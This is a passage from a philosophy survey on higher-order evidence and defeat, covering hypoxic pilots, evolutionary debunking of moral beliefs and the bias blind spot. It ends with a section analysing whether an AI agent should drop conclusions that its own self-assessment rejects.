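If Aisha's belief stays justified, it is harder to say what is wrong with ignoring the altimeter. Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that something is wrong with it, and she calls people who ignore such warnings unreasonable because they show dispositions that are bad for acquiring knowledge or true beliefs. Aisha follows her evidence about the fuel, but in doing so she shows a disposition to keep her conclusions despite warnings, and people with that disposition will keep many wrong conclusions.

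Lasonen-Aarnio, now writing as Maria Lasonen, has built this idea into a general theory called feasibilism. Lasonen (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible*, urges people to manifest the best dispositions available to beings like us, and she judges a disposition by the knowledge it leads to. In Aisha's case, the ideal disposition would be to keep a conclusion despite a warning if the reasoning was sound, and to drop it if it wasn't. But hypoxia feels the same as a clear head, so that disposition isn't feasible for people. They can be disposed to heed such warnings or to ignore them, and heeding them is better, though it will occasionally lead them to give up a true belief. What is feasible depends on the kind of agent, and it may be different for an AI system.

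The book applies the same framework to morality, where it implies that a person can be blameworthy for doing the right thing. For example, if a nurse ignores a warning that she has probably picked up the wrong bottle, the hospital should be alarmed even if she happens to have the right one and gives the patient the correct drug.

Smithies also appeals to dispositions, but concludes that a stubborn pilot never had a properly based belief. Lasonen-Aarnio finds no fault with the belief itself, but criticises how the pilot handled it. Her account therefore fits both intuitions that make the case puzzling, that the altitude has no bearing on the fuel and that ignoring the altitude would be reckless.

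It is less clear which disposition Aisha shows. If she only had to compare 15,000 with 11,000, keeping her belief shows both an excellent disposition to trust very simple comparisons and a terrible disposition to ignore altitude warnings. The theory needs a way to decide which one to assess her by.

The same difficulty affects the question of awareness. Aisha might usually heed warnings but be too preoccupied to connect this one with her sum. As on Smithies's account, the verdict then depends on whether we judge her by her usual responsiveness or by a habit of overlooking warnings when she is busy. Either way, whether she recognised this warning isn't decisive. Recognition matters because a disposition to respond only to warnings that one has no way of noticing isn't feasible, whereas a habit of checking the altimeter is.

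In *Defeatism Defeated*, Baker-Hytch and Benton extend the denial of defeat to ordinary undercutting. In their example, a factory visitor sees red-looking widgets on a conveyor belt and comes to know that they are red. An employee then tells him that red lights are shining on them. If the visitor's evidence includes everything he knows, it includes the fact that the widgets are red, so the probability that they are red is 1 and nothing the employee says can lower it. If his evidence includes only the fact that they look red, the employee's remark can weaken its support for their being red. But then his evidence never favoured "they are red" over "they aren't red and only look it", since the second claim guarantees that they look red and the first can do no more than that. Baker-Hytch and Benton think it would then be a mystery how he came to know their colour by looking.

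They explain the appeal of defeat by the rule that one ought to believe only what one knows. They can then criticise someone for keeping a belief after a warning without supposing that the warning destroyed his knowledge. The argument is strongest against people who model defeat as a fall in probability, and weaker against Christensen, who doesn't.

### The best plan to carry out and the best plan to adopt

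In her 2018 paper, Schoenfield uses a different contrast to explain why standing firm can look both right and wrong. A holiday on the moon would be more exciting than camping, so it would be the better plan to carry out. But someone who adopts the moon plan will probably spend the holiday moping at home, so camping is the better plan to adopt. When we judge whether a plan is a good one to adopt, we have to take into account the cases where the person will fail to carry it out.

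The contrast is easy to calculate for Aisha, using squared error as the measure of inaccuracy. If she is confident to degree x in an answer, her error is (1 − x)² if the answer is true and x² if it is false, so lower scores are better. Her evidence supports one of the two answers to degree 0.99. If she were sure to carry out the plan of being 0.99 confident in whichever answer the evidence supports, her expected error would be tiny:

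0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

But at this altitude, she will identify that answer only half the time. If she adopts the plan, she will therefore be 0.99 confident in whatever answer she happens to reach. That answer has an even chance of being true, since 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, so her expected error is

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.4901

If she plans to move to 0.5 instead, her error is 0.25 whatever the truth is. If she compromises with a confidence of 0.7 in her own answer, her expected error is higher, at 0.29.

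Suppose next that thin air does less damage, and that she identifies the answer her evidence supports 80% of the time. The chance that her own answer is true is then

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

This is also the best confidence for the pilot to plan to have in her answer. In Schoenfield's formula, r is the chance that her answer is correct and x is her confidence in it. The expected error, r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x², is smallest when x equals r, which is 0.794 here. This is slightly below 0.8 because even the answer that the evidence supports is false 1% of the time.

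| Plan | Expected error at 50% reliability | Expected error at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence, and always succeed | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Be 0.99 confident in one's own answer | 0.4901 | 0.2020 |
| Move to 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Match one's confidence to the chance of being right | 0.2500 | 0.1636 |

Schoenfield proves the general point for every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning any measure on which a person expects her own degree of confidence to be more accurate than any other. So the result doesn't depend on measuring accuracy by squared error.

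Defenders of higher-order defeat can't dismiss standing firm as they would the rule "believe whatever is true". Nobody could do better than by carrying out that rule, but it is useless, and it fails as a theory of rationality because it requires people to respond to facts they don't have. Aisha, by contrast, has the figures. Defenders also can't reject standing firm just because it is too hard for her. Schoenfield imagines a sports fan who knows that wishful thinking makes her overconfident about half of her predictions and that fear of disappointment makes her underconfident about the other half. Her biased predictions are irrational even though she can't expect to respond properly to her evidence. Schoenfield instead objects to standing firm because Aisha can expect better results from adopting another plan.

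Her calculation assumes that a pilot who plans to stand firm will trust her own answer. If the pilot instead realised that she couldn't tell which answer her evidence supports, and stayed at 0.5, the two plans would do equally well. The calculation also assumes that thin air leaves pilots able to carry out the cautious plan. Suppose that it makes Aisha overlook the warning on three flights in ten. If she has adopted the cautious plan, her expected error is then

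0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.4901 = 0.322

This is still much better than 0.4901, so the case for the cautious plan holds even if she is quite inattentive. But it doesn't show whether the three warnings she overlooked defeated her beliefs. The plans "move to 0.5 whenever you have a warning" and "move to 0.5 whenever you notice a warning" produce the same results, because she can act only on the warnings she notices. They are equally good plans to adopt, unless the first leads her to check the altimeter more often. In that case, the advantage comes from the checking, which philosophers who believe in normative defeaters say she ought to do.

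### How things look before take-off

The plan to carry out still has a strong claim on rationality, because it fits the standard account of learning from evidence. On that account, people should respond to evidence in the way they would have expected to be most accurate before they got it. Schoenfield had argued in 2015 that this picture is unavailable to anyone who accepts the usual verdicts about higher-order evidence. Suppose that Aisha flies on Monday. Like Christensen's scientist with the drugged breakfast, she can see on Sunday that her state on Monday has no bearing on what the figures show, so

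P(enough fuel | figures) = P(enough fuel | figures, and impaired on Monday) = 0.99

So on Sunday she should hope to be 0.99 confident on Monday if she sees those figures, whether or not she is short of oxygen.

Christensen suggested that what Aisha learns on Monday is really "I am impaired now", which she couldn't have considered in the same way on Sunday. Schoenfield replies that this doesn't help, because on Sunday Aisha can still ask what she should believe if she learns on Monday something that she would then express as "I am impaired now", and the answer is the same as before. Schoenfield illustrates the principle with a café. Learning on a Sunday that it is open today gives you some reason to expect it to open on public holidays, but learning on a Monday that it is open today doesn't, although you would use the same words.

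Defenders of defeat usually assume that, before she boards the plane, an ideal reasoner already has views about what the evidence would support. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, traces the conflict to this assumption. The reasoner's views don't depend on any reasoning she will do in the air, so it is strange that she should doubt them on learning that her reasoning there is unreliable.

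A natural solution is to treat one's reasoning like any other instrument. Suppose you think it 0.8 likely that the wall next door is red. You look at it and it appears red, so you become more confident. Then you learn that your colour vision is no better than chance, and you go back to 0.8. This fits the standard rules of probability. Aisha could likewise treat her reasoning as an instrument for detecting which answer her figures support. Before she calculates, she is 0.5 confident that they support "enough fuel". Her confidence rises when she reaches that conclusion and returns to 0.5 when she reads the altimeter.

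Schoenfield shows that this solution undermines itself. If Aisha should start out 0.5 confident that her figures support "enough fuel" and 0.5 confident that they support the opposite, then, given the figures alone, she should be 0.5 confident that she has enough fuel:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

But then the figures alone support neither answer. If she understands this, she can't sensibly conclude from her calculation that they support "enough fuel", and the instrument has nothing left to detect. Rationality can't be both what the instrument measures and the standard for using it.

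Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst have argued that almost all evidence is partly higher-order evidence, so if the standard rules of probability fail for higher-order evidence, they seem to fail almost everywhere. Elmitt (2026) argues that this worry rests on conflating two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that the failures are much rarer once we separate them.

Schoenfield sketches a way to keep the instrument by giving up the idea that Aisha is uncertain about what rationality requires. She distinguishes the confidence a person would express at once from the confidence she would reach after careful reflection. Before the flight, Aisha has no immediate opinion about what a given set of figures would show, though she would reach 0.99 if she worked it out. Her immediate confidence treats her reflection as an expert. It rises when she learns what she would conclude about the fuel on reflection,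 and it falls back when she learns that thin air has made her reflection unreliable. Throughout, she is unsure about her own reflective opinion, which is a fact about her psychology. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people like Aisha do when they heed a warning, not as a theory of the ideal reasoner.

On this model, Aisha's immediate confidence changes when she recognizes that her reflection is unreliable. If she reads the altimeter without connecting it with her sum, her confidence stays the same. This is a plausible account of how warnings change people's minds. But whether she should have changed her mind in the second case is a question about justification, and we can't answer it by describing her psychology.

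## Does evidence of bias undermine moral beliefs that people go on trusting?

Aisha can check her answer against the fuel left in the tank when she lands, but nobody can check a moral belief that way. Evidence that something irrelevant shaped a moral belief is nevertheless easy to find. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he apparently did so because he had gone to Oxford.

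In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls a factor irrelevant to a person's belief if it influenced the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Most people's moral and political opinions owe something to their upbringing, which is usually irrelevant in this sense. Vavova points out that such influences can't always make a belief irrational, or hardly any belief would be rational. But some clearly matter, as when someone learns she was hypnotised into believing something.

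### The evolutionary debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. The most ambitious debunking arguments concern evolution and morality. Darwin speculated that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. On the leading account, which Klenk summarises, moral thinking spread because it helped our ancestors cooperate. A hunter who shared his kill could expect a share when he came home with nothing, and people who had internalised norms were less likely to take without giving. Evolution probably also influenced the content of some moral beliefs, such as the belief that parents should care for their children.

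Sharon Street and Richard Joyce turned this history into an argument against moral realism, the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Vavova sets out the steps in two papers, *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* and *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

1. Evolution has influenced our moral beliefs.
2. Evolution favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce, not what is morally true.
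3. True moral beliefs and the moral beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce come apart.
4. So a process that is bad at reaching moral truth has influenced our moral beliefs.
5. Beliefs that such a process has influenced are likely to be mistaken.
6. So we have good reason to think that our moral beliefs are mistaken.
7. Nobody can rationally keep a belief that they have good reason to think is mistaken.
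8. So we cannot rationally keep our moral beliefs.

Without step 3, the argument would work just as well against our beliefs about tigers. Evolution doesn't favour true beliefs about tigers for their own sake either, but people with false ones are more likely to be killed by a tiger, so in that case the useful beliefs are also the true ones.

Step 7 is the premise about defeat. The earlier steps concern where our moral beliefs came from and how likely they are to be wrong, and only step 7 concerns how someone who learns this should respond. As it stands, step 7 fits the objective view. A subjectivist would instead say that nobody can rationally keep a belief they have come to think is irrational. The argument would then undermine only the moral beliefs of the people it convinced.

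Street sometimes relies on a stronger premise, that people can rationally keep a belief only if they have good reason, without assuming any of the beliefs in question, to think it is true. She compares evolution to a hypnotist who plants beliefs about American presidents without caring whether they are right. Vavova objects that this premise, like the more demanding version of Independence, leads to widespread scepticism. We can't defend our senses without relying on them, so nearly all our beliefs would be irrational, and the evolutionary story would add nothing to the argument. Vavova prefers step 7 because it lets people keep a belief unless they have good reason to think it is mistaken.

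Street and Joyce both accept that the argument could use another explanation of our moral beliefs in place of evolution. Joyce says an explanation by upbringing would do, provided it nowhere assumed that the beliefs were true. But Joyce thinks the argument threatens the justification of our moral judgements, whereas Street thinks we should keep our moral beliefs and give up realism.

### Klenk's search for an objective account

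As Klenk concedes, no existing objective account of defeat supports the argument, mainly because realists usually think basic moral truths could not have been different. On this view, if survival is good to some extent, it is so in every possible situation.

On one account, new information D undercuts the support that evidence E gives to a claim p if and only if

P(p | E) > P(p | E and D) ≥ P(p)

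If p could not have been false, its objective probability is 1 whatever anyone learns, so the first value can never be greater than the second. One could use people's own degrees of confidence instead, since someone can be unsure of a necessary truth, but Klenk thinks this leads back to the subjective view. Pollock's definition has a similar problem if we read his conditional as about what would happen if the belief were false, because "she would not be in this state unless p were true" is trivially correct when p can't be false.

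Matt Lutz proposes that an undercutter is information that fully explains a person's evidence without implying that her belief is true. Suppose you get an email postponing your job interview, and then a friend in the IT department tells you that pranksters have been sending false emails from the university's server. The prank would explain the email even if nobody had moved the interview. Klenk replies that realists think some moral beliefs have support that doesn't come from observation, and an explanation of our observations would leave that support intact. If a belief could be justified only by the best explanation of our observations, realist moral beliefs would never have been justified, and an evolutionary explanation would have no justification to undermine.

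An example from Klenk suggests that the problem lies in these accounts of defeat, not in the debunking argument. Albert is an expert logician. His friend Patricia, a neurosurgeon, has found a pattern in his brain that appears on the rare occasions when he gets a proof wrong. After he finishes a proof, she tells him that the pattern appeared while he was working on it. Albert should surely become less confident, even though his theorem, if true, could not have been false. Smithies's argument about Aisha, whose figures entail that she has enough fuel, has the same structure. Christensen can explain both cases by saying that the reasoner must bracket her own reasoning, which doesn't require the probability of the conclusion to change.

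So Klenk's result counts against treating evolution like a red light on a wall, but not necessarily against treating it like a warning about altitude. The altitude comparison is also imperfect, because nobody has a record of how often evolved moral beliefs are false. Aisha, by contrast, knows how often pilots at her altitude get their sums wrong, and Patricia knows when the pattern appears in Albert's brain.

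### Modal Security

Some realists reply that evolution couldn't undermine our moral beliefs because it gives us no reason to doubt that they are secure. They rely on Modal Security, a principle Justin Clarke-Doane has defended. Under this principle, information undermines a belief, as opposed to showing that it is false, only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. A sensitive belief is one the person would not hold if it were false. A belief is safe if the person's way of forming it could not easily have given her a false belief about this question or a similar one.

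The principle works well for familiar cases. If you learn that you have swallowed a pill that destroys people's ability to think, you have reason to doubt that your beliefs are safe. If you learn that a red light is shining on the objects in front of you, you have reason to doubt that your belief about their colour is sensitive, since you would think they were red even if they weren't.

Now suppose that "survival is to some extent good" is a necessary truth. The belief is trivially sensitive, because there is no situation in which it is false. It also seems safe, because creatures much like us would probably have evolved to believe the same thing. The evolutionary explanation therefore gives us no reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or that it is safe, so by Modal Security it doesn't undermine the belief.

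Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, answers with two examples. Prince Etienne is so arrogant that he believes he is the strongest boy of his age in Paris. He is right, but only because his father's very efficient secret police keep stronger boys out of the city. His belief is safe, but he doesn't know that it is true. His sister Estrella believes everything in a certain green book because she loves the colour green. The king has ordered his mathematicians to write only true mathematical statements in it, and they never make a mistake. Her beliefs are both safe and sensitive, but they are true because of the king's precautions rather than her own ability. Klenk holds that knowledge is an achievement, like hitting a target through skill in archery, so Estrella doesn't know that the statements in the book are true.

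He adds that learning that one of your beliefs isn't knowledge undermines it. If so, information could undermine a belief without giving you any reason to doubt that the belief is safe and sensitive. Evolution might, like the king, ensure that our moral beliefs are true in a way that is no credit to us. Klenk claims only that Modal Security can't rule this out, not that he has shown it to be true.

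Estrella's case doesn't quite establish this. If she learns only that her love of green made her trust the book, she should have doubts, but she also has reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe, because for all she knows the book could easily have been full of errors. If she learns about the mathematicians as well, she has a better reason to trust the book than she had before. Klenk recognises the general problem, and asks why people who accept that their moral beliefs are safe and sensitive should see evidence of bias as a reason to distrust themselves.

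Clarke-Doane could also reply that someone who learns that her belief isn't knowledge should stop believing that she knows it, but can keep the belief itself. Klenk objects that she would then have to think, "p, but I do not know whether p," which he considers irrational. This is milder than epistemic akrasia, however, since she may still think that her belief is justified. Many people comfortably believe that their lottery ticket will lose while admitting that they don't know it will.

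### Good independent reason

Vavova instead asks when evidence about the cause of a belief should worry us. In her main example, you watch a short video and then read data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data compelling and buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email you that they hid cues in the video shown to half the participants, and that everyone in that half thought the data supported pet therapy. They won't say which group you were in.

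If you have evidence of a 50% chance that you were primed to believe that pet therapy works, it would be a mistake to reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so how lucky that I wasn't primed!" The experimenter, who also knows that he or she might have been primed but has no evidence of a 50% chance of it, could reasonably say the same words. Vavova therefore adopts the less demanding version of Independence, on which you must revise a belief, as far as you are able, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. "Mistaken" covers irrationality, overconfidence and unreliability as well as falsehood.

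The qualification "as far as you are able to" matters because you can't correct for an influence unless you know which way it shifted your belief. Depending on the details, you might have to become more confident or less. Vavova thinks Cohen probably has reason to revise. Setting aside his views on the disputed distinction, he thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. Since their graduates reached opposite conclusions, something other than the truth was apparently influencing at least one group, and he has no independent reason to think it was the other group rather than his own.

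This works because Cohen can set aside one opinion and use the rest of what he knows to assess it. If all our moral beliefs are in doubt at once, we have nothing comparable to use. Vavova presents this as a dilemma for the debunker. If we may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, we can see that evolution pushed us towards some moral truths, and we can use these to correct our other moral beliefs. If we may assume nothing about what is right or wrong, for all we know morality is only about survival and reproduction, so we can't accept step 3 and the argument fails.

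A debunker might reply that we can recognise a hopeless way of forming beliefs about a subject even if we know nothing about that subject. Suppose someone who knows nothing about American politics tries to find out who the nineteenth president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. She knows she has only about a 2% chance of getting it right. Vavova answers that the guesser knows more than she seems to, because she knows that the identity of the nineteenth president has no influence on which slip she draws. To say the same about evolution and morality, we would need to know something about what morality requires.

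The dilemma seems right, but it doesn't show that our moral beliefs are reliable, and Vavova doesn't say that it does. It also doesn't rule out narrower arguments. For example, there are evolutionary explanations of why people distrust those who don't look like them, and we can use other moral beliefs to judge that this distrust is a bad guide to how we should treat anyone. According to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, such selective arguments are incompatible with the global one, which would undermine the moral beliefs they depend on. If the global argument fails for Vavova's reason, that incompatibility is no longer a problem for the selective arguments.

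### Moral disagreement

Disagreement is the other main source of higher-order evidence about moral beliefs. If you think abortion isn't wrong and someone equally careful and well informed thinks it is, at least one of you has probably made a mistake. Roger White argues that evidence of irrelevant influences worries us only because it reveals disagreement of this kind. On this account, Cohen's problem is that clever people trained elsewhere disagree with him, or would if they existed.

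Vavova thinks that disagreement and irrelevant influences are two kinds of evidence of error, and that either can occur without the other. When two friends get different answers to a sum, the cause is probably a miscalculation rather than an irrelevant influence. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out about the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt the opinion.

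Some philosophers have tried to rebuild the evolutionary argument on disagreement. They argue that if our ancestors had evolved differently, their descendants would have disagreed with us about morality, and that this possible disagreement should trouble us as much as a real one. Klenk (2018), in *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, replies that people with an evolutionary history close to ours would share many of our moral beliefs. He argues that those with a remote history, such as the members of Darwin's hive-bee society, would disagree with us but would not be our epistemic peers. Epistemic peers, in his sense, have the same evidence and handle it equally well, or are equally likely to be right.

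Real disagreement is harder to dismiss. On conciliatory views, a person who disagrees with a peer should suspend judgement, which seems to lead to the moral scepticism that Tiozzo wanted to avoid. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, denies that scepticism follows. Her principle suggests one reason. Two people who disagree about a single policy but share most of their values can use those values to judge how reliable the other is. But if they disagree about nearly everything, each has to set aside so much that little is left to show that the other is a peer.

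Agreement can also count as evidence. *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism* (2023) argues that we need other people's agreement to justify our confidence in many moral beliefs. If their agreement supports those beliefs, their disagreement must count against them. Someone could instead keep a disputed belief while showing humility about it, which is the level-splitting approach that *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement* recommends.

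### The bias blind spot

All of these arguments assume that people can apply evidence of error to themselves. Psychologists have found that they often don't. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described various biases and asked people how much they and others were subject to them. In three surveys, people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, than their classmates in a seminar and than other travellers at an airport.

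Pronin, Lin and Ross also ran a follow-up study that closely resembles the philosophers' cases. Participants rated themselves against their peers, and many rated themselves as better than average. The participants then read a description of this tendency and of how it could have affected their answers. Those who had shown the bias generally insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

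Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, found that people who did better on tests of thinking had blind spots at least as large as other people's. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot. Only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person, and people with larger blind spots were more likely to ignore advice.

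The main finding has replicated well. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated parts of the original research in three experiments with 969 people in total. Participants rated themselves as less prone to bias than others by about one standard deviation, which psychologists count as a large difference. They also credited themselves with fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. Because the gap is wider for biases, a general tendency to flatter oneself does not fully explain it. One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it.

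A group average can't show that any particular person is wrong about herself, because some people really are less biased than most. But when nearly everyone claims to be less biased than average, a person's claim is poor evidence that she is.

### A reader who exempts herself

Marta sits on the disciplinary panel of a football league. She reads the file on a player from a club that her own club has always hated, weighs it well, and correctly concludes that he deserves a two-year ban. Then she reads a study in which officials like her judged a single case. 70% of them chose a long ban when the file listed the offender as a rival club's player, but only 30% did when it listed him as a player for their own club. Nearly all of them felt that they had been impartial. Marta finds the study convincing and thinks that it explains a lot about her colleagues, but she believes that she herself goes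 by the facts.

The study is strong evidence about her. If the two groups were alike apart from the file they read, then at least 40 officials in every 100 would ban a rival but not a player from their own club. So among the 70 who would ban a rival, the proportion whose verdict depended on the offender's club is at least

40 / 70 ≈ 0.57

Marta has banned a rival. Unless she has other relevant information about herself, it is more likely than not that she banned him because of his club. Feeling impartial doesn't make this less likely, because the biased officials felt impartial too.

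| View | Is her belief about the ban still justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective view | No | She has strong evidence against her reasoning, whatever she makes of it |
| Loss of doxastic justification only | No | The file still supports the ban, but she no longer holds the belief properly |
| Subjective view (Tiozzo) | Yes | She has not judged her belief irrational |
| Belief about the source (Sturgeon) | Yes | She does not think that her belief rests on rivalry |
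| Reason to believe something about the source (Casullo) | Probably not | The study gives her reason to think that it does |
| What she ought to conclude (Bergmann, Ye) | No | A properly functioning or responsible person would have doubts |
| Level-splitting (Lasonen-Aarnio) | Yes | The file settles the matter, though she is unreasonable to dismiss the study |
| Right reason (Titelbaum) | Yes | The file requires the belief, and she may not conclude otherwise |

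Vavova's principle supports the same conclusion as the objective view here. The study gives Marta a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the file, and it doesn't cast doubt on her other moral beliefs, so she can still use them to think about what a fair penalty would be. But the study doesn't show which way she should revise, because officials may be too harsh on rivals or too lenient with their own players. She could ask someone with no connection to either club to read the file, or suspend judgement until somebody has.

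Some people do have good reason to exempt themselves. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, discusses a case from Andrew Moon in which a pill destroys the reasoning of 95% of those who take it. Before you take it, a trustworthy scientist tells you that you are one of the 5% who are immune. Moon thinks you can then go on trusting yourself, but Klenk is less sure. He imagines Anton, who is immune, and Bert, who isn't but who, because his memory is damaged, seems to remember a scientist saying he was. They feel equally certain, so neither can tell by looking inward which of them is right.

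Marta's position is easier than Anton's, because rivalry between football clubs doesn't destroy people's memories. If the league had tested her on 50 files with the clubs' names switched, and her verdicts had hardly changed, she would have an independent reason to exempt herself. But she has no such record, only the same confidence that the officials in the study had.

### Does the subjective view reward the bias?

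The subjective view protects Marta's belief because she doesn't judge it irrational, and she doesn't judge it irrational because she is biased in her own favour. If that bias weakened and she began to see herself as she sees her colleagues, her belief about the ban would lose its justification. So the blinder she is to her own bias, the better the view protects her beliefs. Her case is worse in one way than that of someone who stubbornly refuses to think about a warning, because she has thought about the study, understood it and applied it correctly to everyone else.

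Tiozzo could answer that the subjective view implies only that her beliefs fit together, which isn't praise, since the same may be true of a fanatic's beliefs. On his later account, her belief about the ban can still be substantively irrational. But anyone who accepts that answer is no longer using the subjective view to explain what is wrong with her verdict on the player.

He might also deny that Marta's beliefs fit together. She thinks that most officials who ban a rival and feel impartial were influenced by the rival's club, and she knows that she banned a rival and felt impartial. She has no special information about herself, yet she is sure that his club didn't influence her. This combination is somewhat incoherent, even though she never judges her belief irrational. But she can easily repair it by deciding that she is unusually fair-minded. Pronin and her colleagues found that people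 have this sort of belief, and it would make Marta's outlook coherent without making her any fairer.

On the objective view, Marta's blindness to her bias doesn't protect her belief, but the view has a problem of its own. Anyone who has read about the bias blind spot has some evidence that she is more biased than she thinks, and if this were enough to defeat her moral beliefs, reading a few psychology papers would leave her with hardly any. Marta's study is more specific, because it concerns people in her role making the kind of decision she has just made and indicates how often a rival's club decides the verdict. A general report that people overlook their own biases is much weaker evidence about any one belief. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief worries a person and gives her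 a reason to inquire further, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. If Marta had read only the general research, she could reasonably have kept her view of the ban for now and asked the league to remove the clubs' names from its files.

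## Should an AI system drop a conclusion that its own self-assessment rejects?

Marta keeps her belief because she never judges it unjustified. An AI system could instead accept a warning, judge its conclusion unjustified and keep it anyway. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that preventing this by building the system to drop whatever it judges unjustified can make it worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

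Agolli's main example is an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agent is looking for security flaws in a software library. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and correctly infers that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record reviews the investigation and finds no specific mistake, but warns that investigations with these features are usually defective. The warning is misleading in this case, but the agent can't know that. The agent's self-assessment, the part of it that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning. The agent still believes that the function is vulnerable, so it is epistemically akratic.

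### The case for obeying the self-assessment

Agolli criticizes a rule called Self-Assessment Authority, which requires an agent to give up any belief it assesses as unjustified. A designer can build this rule in as a veto that automatically withdraws such conclusions. Designers can also reward an agent in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but the agent could learn to change either one to match the other.

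The enkratic requirement doesn't establish the rule, because on the wide-scope reading the agent could drop its self-assessment instead of the conclusion, as the right-reason view recommends here. Agolli therefore considers a better defence that treats the veto as a policy. An agent that can't tell when its self-assessment has been misled can either keep every conclusion despite such warnings or drop every conclusion that receives one. If the warnings are usually right, dropping the conclusions does better on balance. A level-splitter can accept this defence, because it doesn't depend on whether the belief is justified in a particular case.

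The defence assumes that no agent can tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always deferring. Lasonen-Aarnio similarly says that it isn't normally feasible for people to heed only the accurate warnings. If Aisha were sensitive to a slip in her sum, we would expect her to use that sensitivity when she judged her own reasoning. Agolli thinks an AI agent may be different, because information that affects one part of the system may never reach another.

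### Dissociation

A system can contain information about its own errors without using it, and it can use such information in one process but not in another. Agolli calls an agent dissociated when it meets two conditions:

(a) The process that decides whether to keep a challenged conclusion uses an internal signal that carries information about whether the reasoning was sound.

(b) The self-assessment cannot draw on that signal, or on evidence about how reliably the agent keeps conclusions that are soundly reasoned and drops those that aren't.

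Reasoning is sound in this sense if it uses its starting information competently, even if that information is misleading. In the dissociated version of the software case, the agent keeps its conclusion because it has a strong signal that its inference went well. Its self-assessment has no access to that signal, so it agrees with the evaluator's warning.

Agolli tests the policy defence on 1,000 cases in which an agent has reached a conclusion and received a warning. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 900 of the conclusions are ill-founded and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. Always deferring to the warning scores 0, and never deferring scores 100 − 900 = −800. Always deferring is therefore the better policy for an agent with no useful signal about which warnings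 are wrong.

Now suppose that the agent has a signal that appears in 95 of the well-founded cases but only 45 of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores

95 − 45 = +50

This beats both of the other policies. In general, keeping conclusions on the signal beats deferring if the signal favours well-founded conclusions strongly enough to make up for their rarity:

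P(signal | well-founded) / P(signal | ill-founded) > (900 × cost of a bad conclusion) / (100 × value of a good one)

With equal stakes, the ratio has to exceed 9, and here it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. But if a false report of a vulnerability did three times as much harm as a true one did good, the agent would score 95 − 135 = −40 and would do better to defer.

### A reliable critic that is wrong when it matters

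The self-assessment may use information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. In Agolli's example, the self-assessment approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Agent keeps, self-assessment approves |
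| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Agent keeps, self-assessment rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Agent drops, self-assessment approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Agent drops, self-assessment rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, since it approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones. But a veto would change what the agent does only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. With the veto, the agent keeps only the conclusions in the top row, and its score falls from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

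The figure of 920 is less impressive than it looks, because rejecting everything would have been right 900 times. The signal is more accurate overall, with 950 correct verdicts, so in this example a veto would let a worse-informed process overrule a better-informed one. But the same problem can arise when the self-assessment is the better judge overall. It could still be wrong in most of the cases where a veto would act, if its good record came from conclusions that the agent wrongly drops. So a designer who wants to justify a veto has to measure the self-assessment's accuracy in the cases where it would overrule the agent, rather than cite its general accuracy.

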